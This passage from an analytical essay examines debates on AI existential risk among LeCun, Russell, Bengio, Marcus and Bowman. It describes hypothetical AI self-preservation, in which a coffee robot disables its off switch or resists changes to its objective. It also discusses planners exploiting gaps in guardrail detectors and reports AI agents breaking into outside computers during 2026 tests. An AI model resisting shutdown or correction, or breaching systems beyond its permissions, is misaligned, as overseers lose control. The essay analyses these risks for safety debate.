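Pressing the button is better for any *p* above zero. Russell stressed that he had put no hatred, ambition or survival instinct into the robot.

Zador objected that killing people is risky, because they retaliate. Let *r* be the chance that retaliation stops the coffee from arriving. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − r, so the robot presses it only if *r* is smaller than *p*. With a 1% chance of being switched off and a 5% chance of effective retaliation, it leaves the human alone. LeCun's main answer was that designers would put a safeguard into the objective. If they subtract a penalty *h* for harming a person, the robot presses the button only if

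p > r + h

With *p* at 1%, a penalty of 0.02 is already enough, and any sensible designer would set it far higher.

Both answers solve the problem as Russell wrote it, but retaliation deters only a machine weaker than its opponents. As machines become more capable, *r* shrinks, and the dispute is about very capable machines. The penalty covers only the actions the designers thought of, so a robot that loses points for harming people can still lock the kitchen door or disconnect its own off switch and collect the full reward. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could shield its off switch and hurt nobody. Russell replied that researchers were trying to prevent that too.

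LeCun also pointed out that the robot no longer has a reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of errands but not of open-ended goals such as Olds's stock trading, and the robot could do the damage before it delivered anything. He also said that designers would need a way to add new terms to the objective when a machine misbehaved, much as education and laws correct people. But a machine will usually do worse by its present objective if somebody replaces that objective, so it has a reason to prevent the change unless its designers have found a way to make it accept correction.

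LeCun wrote that building such a machine without safeguards would be like building a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid. Russell answered with an example from LeCun's own employer, Facebook. LeCun had mentioned that the company stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this showed that clever people had already given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, because the company had noticed the side effects and corrected them. The correction supports LeCun's view, but the example also supports Russell's, because the system had already run on the wrong objective for some time and had no means of resisting the change.

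Bengio, acting as an informal moderator, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem while Russell was not. LeCun then said he thought everyone agreed that nobody can foresee all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so when something goes wrong. He thought they still disagreed about how likely it was that someone would accidentally build a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change.

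LeCun is probably right that intelligence alone does not create a drive to dominate. But the coffee robot is dangerous without any such drive, so the point does little to show that AI will be safe. As the exchange went on, LeCun himself relied less on the claim that AI would lack bad drives and more on good safeguards.

Russell's example also proves less than his tone implied, because it shows that a machine can have a reason to disable people but not how often real machines would. The alignment researcher Alex Turner complained in his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that "confusion hangs thick in the air". He thought the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is a machine's best course, or that a machine learns to seek it. An essay quoted in a discussion of the Munk Debate, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, gives the example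 of a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and *N* options. Saying that the agent leans toward one option means only that the probability of that option is above 1/*N*, so with a million options the probability can still be tiny.

However, developers do not choose a system's desires at random. They train systems to finish tasks despite obstacles, and a shutdown is an obstacle. They can also train systems to defer to people. Only experiments can show which tendency is stronger, and neither LeCun nor Russell offered any in 2019.

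### Gradual progress toward an unknown design

LeCun often compares asking how to make AI safe to asking somebody in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. The question had no answer then because turbojets did not exist, but engineers later made them extremely reliable. He expects the same with human-level AI. He predicts that researchers will first build systems that work in a similar way to the human mind but are much less intelligent, and run them in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where they can do no damage. They will then make the systems smarter step by step. He told The Hub that if researchers cannot make human-level AI safe, they will not build it.

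This is a reasonable description of how most technologies became safe, and his case relies on it more than on the point about domination. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures should be only slightly worse, and engineers can learn from them. LeCun accepted in 2019 that there would be mistakes, and recalled that early jetliners lost their wings. People could learn from those crashes because each one killed only the people on one aircraft, and the method depends on early failures being visible and survivable in the same way.

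In the 2019 exchange, Bengio wrote that as tools and organizations become more powerful, it becomes easier for them to exploit gaps in the rules, and each gap does more damage, which leaves less time to react. Gradual progress also does not guarantee that failures will be visible. A system may behave well in a sandbox because it has no opportunity to misbehave there. A commenter in *Debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and more* thought professional habit divided the two sides, since LeCun trusted experiment and repair, while Russell had to show why this problem needed a theory beforehand.

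LeCun's assurance that people will not build unsafe AI is weaker. It assumes that everyone who could build it will recognize the danger and stop. As examples of such restraint, he cited the nuclear-powered cars considered in the 1950s and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered rocket. But Orion ended soon after the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. Governments had to agree on that ban, and they kept building nuclear weapons, which gave them an advantage over their rivals. Advanced AI offers companies and armies a similar advantage. In Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'*, Erez Firt, who manages an academic center for the humanities and AI in Israel, objected that Chernobyl happened even though people have always meant to build things safely.

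LeCun infers from the absence of a design for human-level AI that it is too early to worry. Bengio told The Hub that he would worry even if human-level AI were 20 years away, because preparation takes time, and he pointed to the decades that governments had spent doing little about climate change.

### Objective-driven AI as a proposal for alignment

LeCun's talk of guardrails refers to a particular technical plan. In slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) said he aimed for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He calls the design objective-driven AI. It is the safety part of the planning system he proposed in 2022, which looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. It is a proposal for alignment, since it is meant to make a machine do what its users intend without harming anyone, although LeCun has little patience with much of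 the alignment field.

In simplified form, the machine adds up two kinds of cost over the states *s* that it predicts for each step *t* of a plan:

total cost = Σ [task(s_t) + guardrails(s_t)]

The task cost falls as the machine gets closer to finishing the job. The guardrail cost rises when a predicted state is dangerous. A kitchen robot might have a guardrail against moving its arm quickly while it holds a knife near a person.

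Developers make an LLM safer mainly by fine-tuning it, which is further training on examples or ratings of good behavior. This changes what the model tends to write, but an unusual request can still get a bad answer because no separate component checks the consequences first. LeCun's design has the advantage of making that check part of how the machine chooses every action. Another advantage is that engineers can find, read and change the guardrail, whereas an LLM's tendencies are spread across billions of numbers.

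The guardrail term raises the same difficulty of specifying what people want, because "danger to a person" has to become a number that the machine can calculate. The world model describes a situation with a long list of learned values, none of which is labeled as danger, so somebody has to train a detector to recognize it. Any detector makes mistakes, and a planner is good at finding them. If the detector misses one dangerous plan in 1,000, and the robot considers 10,000 dangerous plans that would each do the job faster than any safe one, the detector will wrongly pass about ten. The robot will then choose one of those ten, because they have the lowest total cost.

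Bengio raised a version of this problem in 2019. LeCun had suggested that if AI became too clever for people to set its objectives, equally powerful AI could set them. He compared this to a type of image generator in which one neural network judges the output of another. Bengio replied that learned judges tend to be biased, and that training a generator against a judge that never changes does not work. He said he was not afraid of the research, but that there was a lot of it left to do.

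Setting the strength of the guardrail is also hard. If it forbids every risk to people, the robot cannot carry hot coffee past anyone, but if it only adds a penalty, a valuable enough task can outweigh that penalty. The guardrail can also evaluate only what the world model predicts, so it will miss any harm that comes after the plan ends or that the model has learned to leave out of its predictions.

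Russell proposed instead to stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to do its job without side effects and to leave alone anything whose value it does not know. LeCun's plan is partly similar, since handlers could train part of the machine's objective by interacting with it. He has sometimes talked of the machines having emotions, and Firt took him to mean that they would feel as people do and that people could control them through those feelings. A summary of one of his panels, *Do LLMs Understand*, suggests that he meant something narrower by emotion, namely the machine's anticipation of how well or badly things will turn out. Such anticipation is useful for planning, but it is not sympathy.

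His plan creates a problem for his first premise, because Russell's argument applies most directly to machines that search for the best way to achieve an objective, and LeCun wants to build such machines. He defended the choice in February 2026, after Bengio said at a summit in Delhi that AI should make predictions without goals, since goals could give it dangerous drives. LeCun answered that AI should have goals, with guardrails that it must obey by construction, according to the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). He regards LLMs as unsafe because they lack objectives.

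LeCun acknowledged to The Hub in 2023 that his plan was a potential solution "which we haven't built", so nobody knew if it worked. A few sentences later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." An untested design cannot justify calling the risk preposterous, though it can justify a research program.

### Good AI against bad AI

LeCun's second argument is that other machines could defend people against a dangerous AI. In 2019 he wrote that a machine built solely to neutralize a hostile superintelligence would win every time if it had similar computing power, because "specialized machines always beat general ones". He compared such machines to police with authority over AI systems only. By 2023 he was also citing social media companies, which use AI to find and remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

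The rule about specialized machines was already doubtful when he wrote it. AlphaZero, which used one general method for three board games, had beaten Stockfish, a leading chess-only program, though each copy of AlphaZero trained on a single game. Content moderation is not a close parallel because it can miss many posts and still be worthwhile, while a defense against an attack that could kill millions has to work nearly every time.

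LeCun argued that a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, since a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. By the same reasoning, a modest AI in the wrong hands could do great harm to people who have a better one. Whether the defender wins depends on the weapon, because better software can repair a security flaw within hours, but vaccinating a population against a new disease takes much longer.

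The idea also assumes that the defending AIs obey. If nobody knows how to control a very powerful AI, there is no reliable good AI to send against a bad one. As Bengio understood Russell's objection, the guard machines might leave people worse off, because they would carry weapons and could have faulty objectives. So, at least when the threat comes from the AI itself, LeCun's premise about defense is sound only if his premise about guardrails is too. The defense premise is more persuasive when the threat is human criminals using AI and both sides can control their systems.

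### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2023 LeCun wrote on X that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry. He later accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of moral dishonesty for pursuing AGI while warning of its risks, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. His criticisms reflect a consistent worry about concentrated power. According to the panel summary, his biggest fear is that AI will not be open source, leaving a handful of companies in control of the flow of information.

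The charge is weak as an argument about extinction, because a company can profit from a warning that is true. The motive also does not fit everyone who has given the warning. Bengio is an academic, and Hinton left Google so that he could speak openly. Meta itself was giving away its models when LeCun made the accusation and had an obvious interest in avoiding strict rules.

As an argument about policy, it deserves more attention. A large firm can afford lawyers and safety tests that a university laboratory cannot, so heavy rules on research may well protect the leading firms. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun proposed regulating products but not research and development. That would spare universities, but it would miss any harm a system does in testing, before a company has a product to sell. AI agents broke into outside organizations' computers during tests in 2026.

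### The Munk Debate

The Munk Debates are a Canadian series in which two teams argue over a motion and the audience votes before and after. The motion in Toronto on June 22, 2023, was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had helped lead the call for a six-month pause that spring. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute.

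All four had set out their cases to The Hub beforehand. Tegmark saw three routes to disaster. An AI might pursue a goal that conflicts with human interests, or a person might tell an obedient AI to kill as many people as possible. The third route, which he thought people discussed least, was that companies, armies and governments that hand decisions to AI defeat those that do not, until people no longer control anything important. Bengio stressed misuse and how easily self-preservation becomes a subgoal. Mitchell said that current systems have no desires and that reports exaggerate their independence. She cited a story that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. She had looked into it and found that a human tester had suggested using a worker and typed everything in.

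On stage, LeCun repeated that engineers would build these systems step by step and would not build unsafe ones. According to Firt, he said they could start with an AI as intelligent as a cat, then a dog and finally a human, making each one safe before building the next. In the most telling reply, recorded in the short commentary *Munk Debate on AI*, Bengio said that if LeCun was proposing solutions to the safety problem, he must believe "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed".

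That exchange shows one way the teams talked past each other. LeCun was estimating the danger that would remain after engineers had done their work, while Bengio meant the danger that made the work necessary. The two views are compatible, and LeCun more or less holds both.

The two sides also had different thresholds in mind. Tegmark said his side was "just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", while LeCun called the risk "negligible". Two people who both put the chance of extinction at one in 10,000 could have voted on opposite sides. An online summary of the debate reported Bengio's estimate of 10% to 50% as the probability of an existential catastrophe, but he wrote in to explain that it referred to the arrival of superhuman AI and that he had obtained it from a show of hands at a research workshop.

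The motion did not specify a date or type of AI, but much of the argument concerned LLMs and the next few years. Mitchell mainly argued that talk of superintelligence was unfounded speculation at present. Even if she was right, this did not show that AI research would never produce a threat. Her claim also set her apart from LeCun, who expected superhuman AI and thought people could make it safe. The commentary on the debate described it as unfortunate that he had no partner who shared this view and could defend it. It also suggested a motion on whether to slow AI research, which would have separated the policy question from the factual one.

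The case for the motion also had gaps. On MLST's podcast episode *Munk Debate on AI*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster objected that Tegmark never gave a credible account of how AI would cause extinction. That is a fair criticism of his performance, but Bengio's case depended less on such an account, because misuse by people requires no new theory of how machines develop goals.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organizers collected the second vote by email. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a win for LeCun and Mitchell, with a swing of three percentage points against the motion. That means about 64% still supported it, though other figures, as low as 61%, circulated online.

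In a separate notice, Munk Debates (2023) mistakenly described this as only 3% of the audience changing their opinions. Three points is the net difference between the people who switched in each direction, and many more may have switched. If just under 9% of each camp had changed sides, the supporters would have lost about six points and gained three, because theirs was the larger camp. That would give the official result without either team being more persuasive.

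The sample is also a problem. Even if 1,000 people chosen at random had replied to the email, the margin of error would have been about three points, as large as the swing. Respondents were not a random sample, and Munk Debates did not publish how many replied. LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules, but the vote is not evidence that they changed many minds. Nearly two-thirds of respondents still thought AI research posed an existential threat.

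### Which premises depend on weak language models

One part of LeCun's case depends on LLMs falling short of human-level intelligence. He told The Hub that they were "intrinsically unsafe", and that if simply enlarging them did lead to human-level intelligence, the result would be unsafe too. He was not worried because he did not believe this would happen. If he is wrong, by his own account human-level AI could arrive in a form that nobody knows how to make safe.

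Some of LeCun's supporting evidence depended on the weakness of AI systems at the time and is now dated. In 2019 he told Russell that essentially no AI systems were autonomous, because people trained them in advance and they then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. In 2023 he said it was hard to keep the best systems running for an hour without a crash. LLM-based agents now pursue goals over many steps, and in METR's tests they have completed tasks that take a skilled person hours.

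LeCun's claims about domination, guardrails, defensive AI and regulatory capture don't depend on LLMs being weak, and would apply equally to a machine built at AMI Labs. But progress in LLMs is a problem for his guardrail plan, because objective-driven AI can protect people only if it replaces LLMs before they become dangerous.

LeCun has changed his emphasis more than his conclusion. He thought human-level AI might come within five to ten years, through new designs, according to Digital Watch's session summary *Steering the future of AI*. In February 2026 he said that machines would probably surpass human intelligence gradually, over decades, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). The two forecasts are compatible, since reaching human intelligence and surpassing it are different milestones, but the later forecast sounds less urgent.

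LeCun spoke in Seoul on October 12, 2026, after Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for slower AI development. He still considered an AI takeover science fiction, as Park (2026) reported in the Korean article *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*. He said that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity, and that developing it with proper safety standards was safer than building jets. He thought that outside mathematics and software, it only reproduced knowledge people had already accumulated.

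He also said in Seoul that developers could fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. In 2024 he had contrasted safety by design with safety by fine-tuning, and in 2023 he had called LLMs inherently unsafe. These statements are consistent if he thinks fine-tuning is adequate for a chatbot but not for a machine that acts by itself. However, developers now build agents from the same fine-tuned models. In the Hub interview, he predicted that LLMs of this kind would disappear within five years, by June 2028.

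## Marcus's warnings about unreliable AI

LeCun argued in Seoul that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. Marcus agrees, but he thinks it can do a great deal of harm anyway.

Marcus explained why in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, a March 2023 essay. Hinton had just said it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, and Marcus had repeated the warning on Twitter. This surprised people who knew him as a critic of LLMs, and some asked whether he had changed his mind. He still thought LLMs had little to do with AGI, and he borrowed LeCun's word "off-ramp" to say so. But he objected to people treating the risk from AI as only the risk from superintelligence.

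### Power and access

Marcus argued that many people of ordinary intelligence have caused terrible problems, and he thought what mattered most was usually their power, which in practice often means access. In his extreme example, an idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. He applied the same reasoning to LLMs. Their mistakes did little damage when they were a laboratory curiosity, but by 2023 millions of people were using them, and companies were starting to connect them to other programs. Adept.AI had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool. Marcus used the term "mediocre AI" risk for the risk from unreliable AI that is in use everywhere.

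A rough formula, which is not Marcus's own, shows how the argument works:

harm = number of uses × failure rate × damage per failure

Wide deployment raises the first term and access raises the third, while better models mostly lower the second. If people ask a chatbot 100 million questions a day and one answer in a million is dangerous, it gives 100 dangerous answers a day. If engineers then cut the failure rate to a tenth while use grows twentyfold, the number doubles to 200, so a much better model can still do more harm in total.

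One of Marcus's examples, the story of GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA, was weaker than it looked, because Mitchell found that a human tester had done much of the work. The story is still some evidence of what a person can do with a model's help, which was his main concern.

### Fraud, propaganda, terrorism and weapons

Marcus drew the criminal uses from a report that Europol, the European Union's police agency, had published the day before. Europol expected LLMs to make phishing (messages that trick people into giving away money or passwords) faster, more convincing and far more common. The models could also imitate a particular person's writing style. Europol made a more modest claim about terrorism, saying that LLMs could help people find information about financing and anonymous file sharing.

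Marcus went much further than Europol. He suggested that terrorism aided by LLMs, perhaps together with mass propaganda, could lead to nuclear war or the deliberate release of a pathogen worse than the Covid-19 virus.

These crimes differ in how much they depend on a reliable model. A fraudster who sends a million messages and fools one reader in 10,000 has 100 victims and loses almost nothing on the rest. Propaganda works in much the same way. But a mediocre model would be a poor guide to making a pathogen, because one wrong step can ruin the work. Marcus's argument is therefore convincing for fraud and propaganda, but causing a pandemic would require a much better model or a much better-trained terrorist.

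Marcus's scenario for nuclear war is more plausible, because governments already have the weapons and AI would be used only to deceive. He told the news agency AFP in June 2023 that somebody might use AI to manipulate the markets, that Americans might wrongly blame Russia, and that the quarrel might escalate. He gave no probability for this, and had written in March that "we have no earthly idea" how likely such events were.

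Unreliable AI inside weapons systems is the closest parallel to the idiot with the nuclear codes. In July 2025 Marcus noted a Washington Post report that the US Defense Department had begun using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. He feared that LLMs might eventually command drones and even nuclear weapons. The report supports only the first step of that scenario, since using a chatbot doesn't put it in charge of weapons. But his reasoning is sound, because even a very low failure rate would be too high in a missile-warning system.

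### What he asked the Senate for

On May 16, 2023, Marcus testified before a Senate subcommittee beside Sam Altman and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he spent most of his opening statement on harms that had already occurred or seemed close. A chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Another model seemed to have played a part in a person's suicide. He was also frightened by Auto-GPT, an early AI agent with access to the internet and source code. Outside developers had built it within weeks of a new OpenAI release.

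Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that some AI developers might, on purpose or by accident, kill everybody. He then wanted two or three specific rules from each of them. Marcus proposed:

1. A safety review before any widespread release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for medicines. The developer would have to convince outside scientists that the benefits outweighed the harms.
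2. An agency that monitors products after release and can recall them. Marcus called for a recall of AI agents after the break-ins of 2026.
3. Public money for research on making AI trustworthy, including systems that can reason about what they are doing. He said current technology was poor at behaving ethically and honestly.

He also wanted a Cabinet-level body for AI and eventually an international one modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, but focused on AI safety.

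The first proposal follows from his argument about scale. He worried about products that reach 100 million people without external review, and a review before release would catch some failures while few people depended on the product. He had signed the letter calling for a pause in training, but he told Senator Josh Hawley that the pause should apply to deployment. This put him fairly close to LeCun's position on regulation, which also did not cover harm done during testing.

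The proposed agency met several objections. Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing bodies. Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough scientists. Marcus shared part of Hawley's worry and warned of regulatory capture, as LeCun did later that year. He wanted independent scientists to help hold the companies to account, but their involvement would not make the rules cheaper for small firms to follow.

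Extinction hardly came up at the hearing. Near the end, Marcus remarked that participants had barely discussed long-term risk, and added, "I don't think that's where we are right now." Earlier, when speaking about jobs, he had said AGI was "maybe" 50 years away. But he also told Kennedy that safety research had to cover the short and the long term.

### Extinction, from 1% to 3%

Marcus limited his doubts about existential risk to the present, though his public statements that spring could sound contradictory. On May 20, The Good Fight's podcast episode *Will Humanity Survive AI?* (2023) presented him as believing that superior AI might seriously threaten humanity once it emerged. About two weeks later, he told AFP that existential threats might be "overblown", according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*. He was not very concerned about extinction "at least for now",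 since nobody had described a concrete enough way for it to happen.

He had also declined to sign a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Some signatories were trying to build AGI, and he asked why they were working on it if they believed the warning. This is a fair question about their conduct, but it does not show whether the warning is true.

Marcus mentioned a figure of 1% on Twitter in March 2023, but it should not count as his first p(doom). He explained in his essay that it was only a thought experiment, though he was sure the true figure was not zero.

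Marcus defended a low estimate of p(doom) on May 15, 2025, in a two-hour debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the risk of extinction. Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025) framed the question as whether p(doom) is about 50% or below 1%. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, published that July, Marcus wrote that in May he had thought catastrophe likely but extinction "vanishingly unlikely", because humans are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet. He had also thought AI was unlikely to be malicious any time soon. He feared bad actors more, but expected that people could eventually stop even a homemade biological weapon, perhaps after it had done a lot of damage.

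By July his estimate was "maybe 3%". He listed eleven conditions that might together be enough to ruin the planet, and said that Musk met them. Nine describe the person or his position, including influence over information, leverage over governments, a desire for military contracts and a reckless indifference to humanity. The other two are that the AI has a great deal of power, though not necessarily much intelligence, and that its makers have poor control over it.

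Several events had prompted the list. When Musk unveiled Grok 4 on July 9, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it was not, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Grok was also producing antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. xAI said a few small changes had caused this, and Marcus inferred that the company aligned its models by trial and error. It seemed to have skipped the usual safety checks or done them badly. Musk also hoped to build tens of billions of robots, and almost no regulation restrained him.

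Marcus was still "betting on Team Human". He stood by his earlier points about diversity and resourcefulness, and thought there was almost no chance of a billion robots by 2030. In his view, Musk was losing political influence, and Grok was hardly smart enough to plan the conquest of the world. He also thought there was time to keep LLMs out of military systems and to find better methods of alignment.

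The events hardly justify so large an increase. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. If Marcus started at 0.5%, moving to 3% required evidence about six times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that is not. If "vanishingly unlikely" meant 0.1%, the evidence had to be about 31 times as likely. A few bad days at xAI are weaker evidence than that, and Musk's wealth, followers and temperament were already known in May. Marcus himself said that one of the conditions, Musk's leverage over governments, had weakened since then.

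More charitably, Marcus may have noticed a route to disaster he had previously left out. Correcting an omission can change an estimate a lot without much new evidence. But his essay ends with the danger that somebody like Musk could spread an AI that causes "significant harm to the world", a phrase Altman had used at the Senate hearing. Significant harm is a much lower bar than extinction. Billions of badly controlled robots might kill a great many people, yet Marcus did not explain how they would kill the last survivors, as he had pressed others to do. The 3% is best read as a sign of alarm rather than a precise estimate.

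### The charge against people who predict imminent AGI

In March 2026, Marcus argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the people warning most loudly of extinction had wanted to slow AI down but had sped it up. He said they had given AI companies free publicity and helped them become rich by repeating that LLMs would soon transform the world. He said they had also convinced politicians that the technology was essential to national survival.

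Marcus's main example was a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Dario Amodei had resisted the use of his company's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected his terms and reached an agreement with Altman, whose contract Marcus called weak and full of loopholes. Marcus thought Hegseth's aggression was "perhaps in part" due to the hype. He feared that governments might as a result use unreliable AI in war and escalate a conflict by accident, and that false alarms now would lead people to ignore a true one later.

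Marcus drew on an essay by the writer Casey Mock, who accused the "doomer community" of assuming that actors are sensible and forgetting that some are impulsive or dishonest. That is unfair to at least one of Marcus's targets, Max Tegmark, whose tweet had prompted an unpublished draft of the essay. In 2023, Tegmark had already described rivalry between armies and governments as a route to disaster.

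The claim about cause is also weak. AI companies had strong reasons to advertise their products, and armies want better software whether or not anybody predicts AGI. Marcus offered no evidence that Hegseth had listened to the people Marcus was blaming. Marcus himself had publicized Hinton's warning in 2023 and signed the pause letter that Tegmark helped lead. He wrote then that criticizing people for focusing on the "wrong risks" helped nobody.

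Shapira is one of the people who say that AGI is near. In Berkeley in June 2026, though not in answer to Marcus, he argued that superintelligence is coming soon, that developers will fail to align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would lead to a lethal outcome. If superintelligence is coming soon, keeping quiet to avoid hype would leave the public unprepared. Marcus's charge therefore depends on his belief that AGI is not imminent. If AGI is many years away, the warnings have caused the harms of hype prematurely, but those harms may be worth accepting if it is close.

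Noah Smith, an economics writer who had himself written that AI would inevitably disempower humanity, made a related criticism. In an interview published by Shapira, Smith said that Shapira and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent theorist of AI risk, had achieved nothing in policy because they spoke to officials as they would to members of an online forum. Smith's complaint does not depend on when AGI arrives, which makes it harder for Shapira to dismiss.

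### What more capable systems do to the argument

Marcus's March 2026 essay included a long passage he had drafted the previous summer. In it, he wrote that forecasts of AGI within two or three years did not "pass the sniff test". He wrote that LLMs failed at counting letters, that a $55 Atari console could beat one at chess, and that he was hard-pressed to find any field in which they acted without human intervention. The claim about human intervention was out of date by 2026, when METR was measuring many-hour tasks that models completed by themselves.

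As AI becomes more capable, accidents may become rarer per use, but people will trust the systems with more, so the total number of accidents can rise. Crime becomes easier, and a good enough model could give real help with the pathogen that a mediocre one could not. Marcus's conclusion that AI is dangerous therefore holds whether or not the models improve, but it is difficult to test because he expects serious harm in both cases. In most of his warnings, he also does not say how much harm should have occurred by what date.

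His reassurances are more vulnerable. His reasons for optimism in July 2025 included that humans are diverse and widespread, that Grok was not very smart, and that there was still time. The first will hold however good AI becomes, but each improvement in LLMs weakens the other two. If his critics are right that he underestimates the technology, he should be more worried about extinction than he is.

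### What kind of skeptic he is

Marcus is skeptical of one extinction scenario, in which a machine rapidly improves itself, escapes control and pursues some strange goal. He finds Nick Bostrom's example, a superintelligence that turns everything into paper clips, contrived. He also doubts that anything like it will happen soon. But he told the senators that machines might become much better at improving themselves in two years or in twenty, and he ended his March 2026 essay by saying that even "10-20 years" would not be a lot of time to prepare.

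Calling Marcus a skeptic of existential risk itself is misleading. A 3% chance of extinction, taken literally, means about 240 million expected deaths among people alive today. That figure would have put him on Tegmark's side at the Munk Debate.

Extinction is also not the only existential risk. Marcus told the Senate that he feared "a kind of technocracy combined with oligarchy", in which a few companies shape what everyone believes through systems trained on data that outsiders cannot inspect. He did not say this would be permanent, but if it were, it could count as an existential catastrophe even if no machine were smarter than the ones he calls mediocre.

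## Bowman's argument against understating language models

Marcus's warnings begin from the claim that language models are unreliable. In October 2021 Bowman told his fellow NLP researchers that many of them were taking such claims too far. He first circulated his paper as "When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution" and published it in May 2022 as *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. By "underclaiming" he meant scholarly claims that imply the best systems are significantly less capable than they are. He agreed that hype was a problem, but he told Potts in 2023 that his colleagues treated overstating a system's abilities as close to misconduct and considered understating them "excusable or even desirable".

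### How a 2017 result became a limit on every model

Bowman's clearest example is a 2017 reading test by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, which Marcus cited in his "Critical Appraisal". Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to the passages, and these fooled many of the best programs of the day but not people.

Those programs all predated modern pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large amount of general text and only then from examples of the task. Pretrained models did much better on the two sets of altered passages. Bowman gave these scores out of 100, which measure how closely a program's answers match the correct ones:

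| Model | Year | Original passages | First altered set | Second altered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

In an award-winning 2020 paper, the computational linguist Tal Linzen cited Jia and Liang as evidence that when "current deep learning systems" are given cases unlike their training data, their behavior is "unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans". Bowman objected that the best programs in Jia and Liang's 2017 study made more than twice as many errors as the best systems now available, so nobody could assume that newer systems failed in the same way or as often. Linzen's wording also implied that the weakness was a basic feature of neural networks. Bowman found similar statements in other widely cited papers.

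By this standard Marcus did nothing wrong when he cited the same result in January 2018, because it was only a few months old.

The scores support Bowman's objection to the word "current", but they also support Linzen a little. The distraction lowered ReasoNet's score by 42 points on the first altered set, and it still lowered XLNet's by 20. The weakness had roughly halved in two years but had not gone away. Bowman knew of no results on this test for models newer than 2019, so he was extrapolating when he assumed that the improvement had continued.

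### Old models, definitions and trick questions

Researchers can also understate progress by studying models that are only slightly out of date. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference, all of which analyzed pretrained models. None looked at a model released after the summer of 2019, and five looked only at BERT, which came out in 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. Good analysis takes time, but anyone who reads such a literature ends up comparing the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. For example, on a set of Winograd schemas, puzzles that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have substituted with little effort, scored 96%.

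Bowman also gave the example of researchers citing a 2020 argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller as if it predicted how a model would perform on tasks that involve only text. Bender and Koller had argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepted this if meaning is the relation between language and the world outside it. But on that definition a program could translate well without using meaning at all, so the argument does not predict performance on text-only tasks.

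He also criticized how researchers reported results from adversarial test sets, which people build by collecting questions that a particular model gets wrong. That model scores zero by design, and similar models will probably do badly too. Because people disagree about some answers, someone could build such a test on which a careful human scored zero. Yet Bowman found a paper that used results from an adversarial test to claim that language models ignore negation.

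These examples show that underclaiming happened in respected work. Because Bowman chose most of them by hand, they do not show how common it was, or that it was more common than hype. His explanation for underclaiming was also incomplete. When he posted a draft online, a reader pointed out that researchers promoting a new method benefit from making existing ones look bad, whatever they think of hype. Bowman largely agreed and conceded that he had been too generous about some authors' motives.

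Bowman does not mention Marcus or LeCun, even in his references. Marcus's co-author Ernest Davis appears only in the reference list, for the 2011 paper on Winograd schemas that he wrote with two others. Bowman used this test, which Davis had helped design, as evidence of how quickly models were improving. Bowman did criticize one NYU colleague, Linzen, who had joined the university in 2020. They seem to have been on good terms, since Bowman thanks Linzen for comments on a draft.

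### Credibility and preparation

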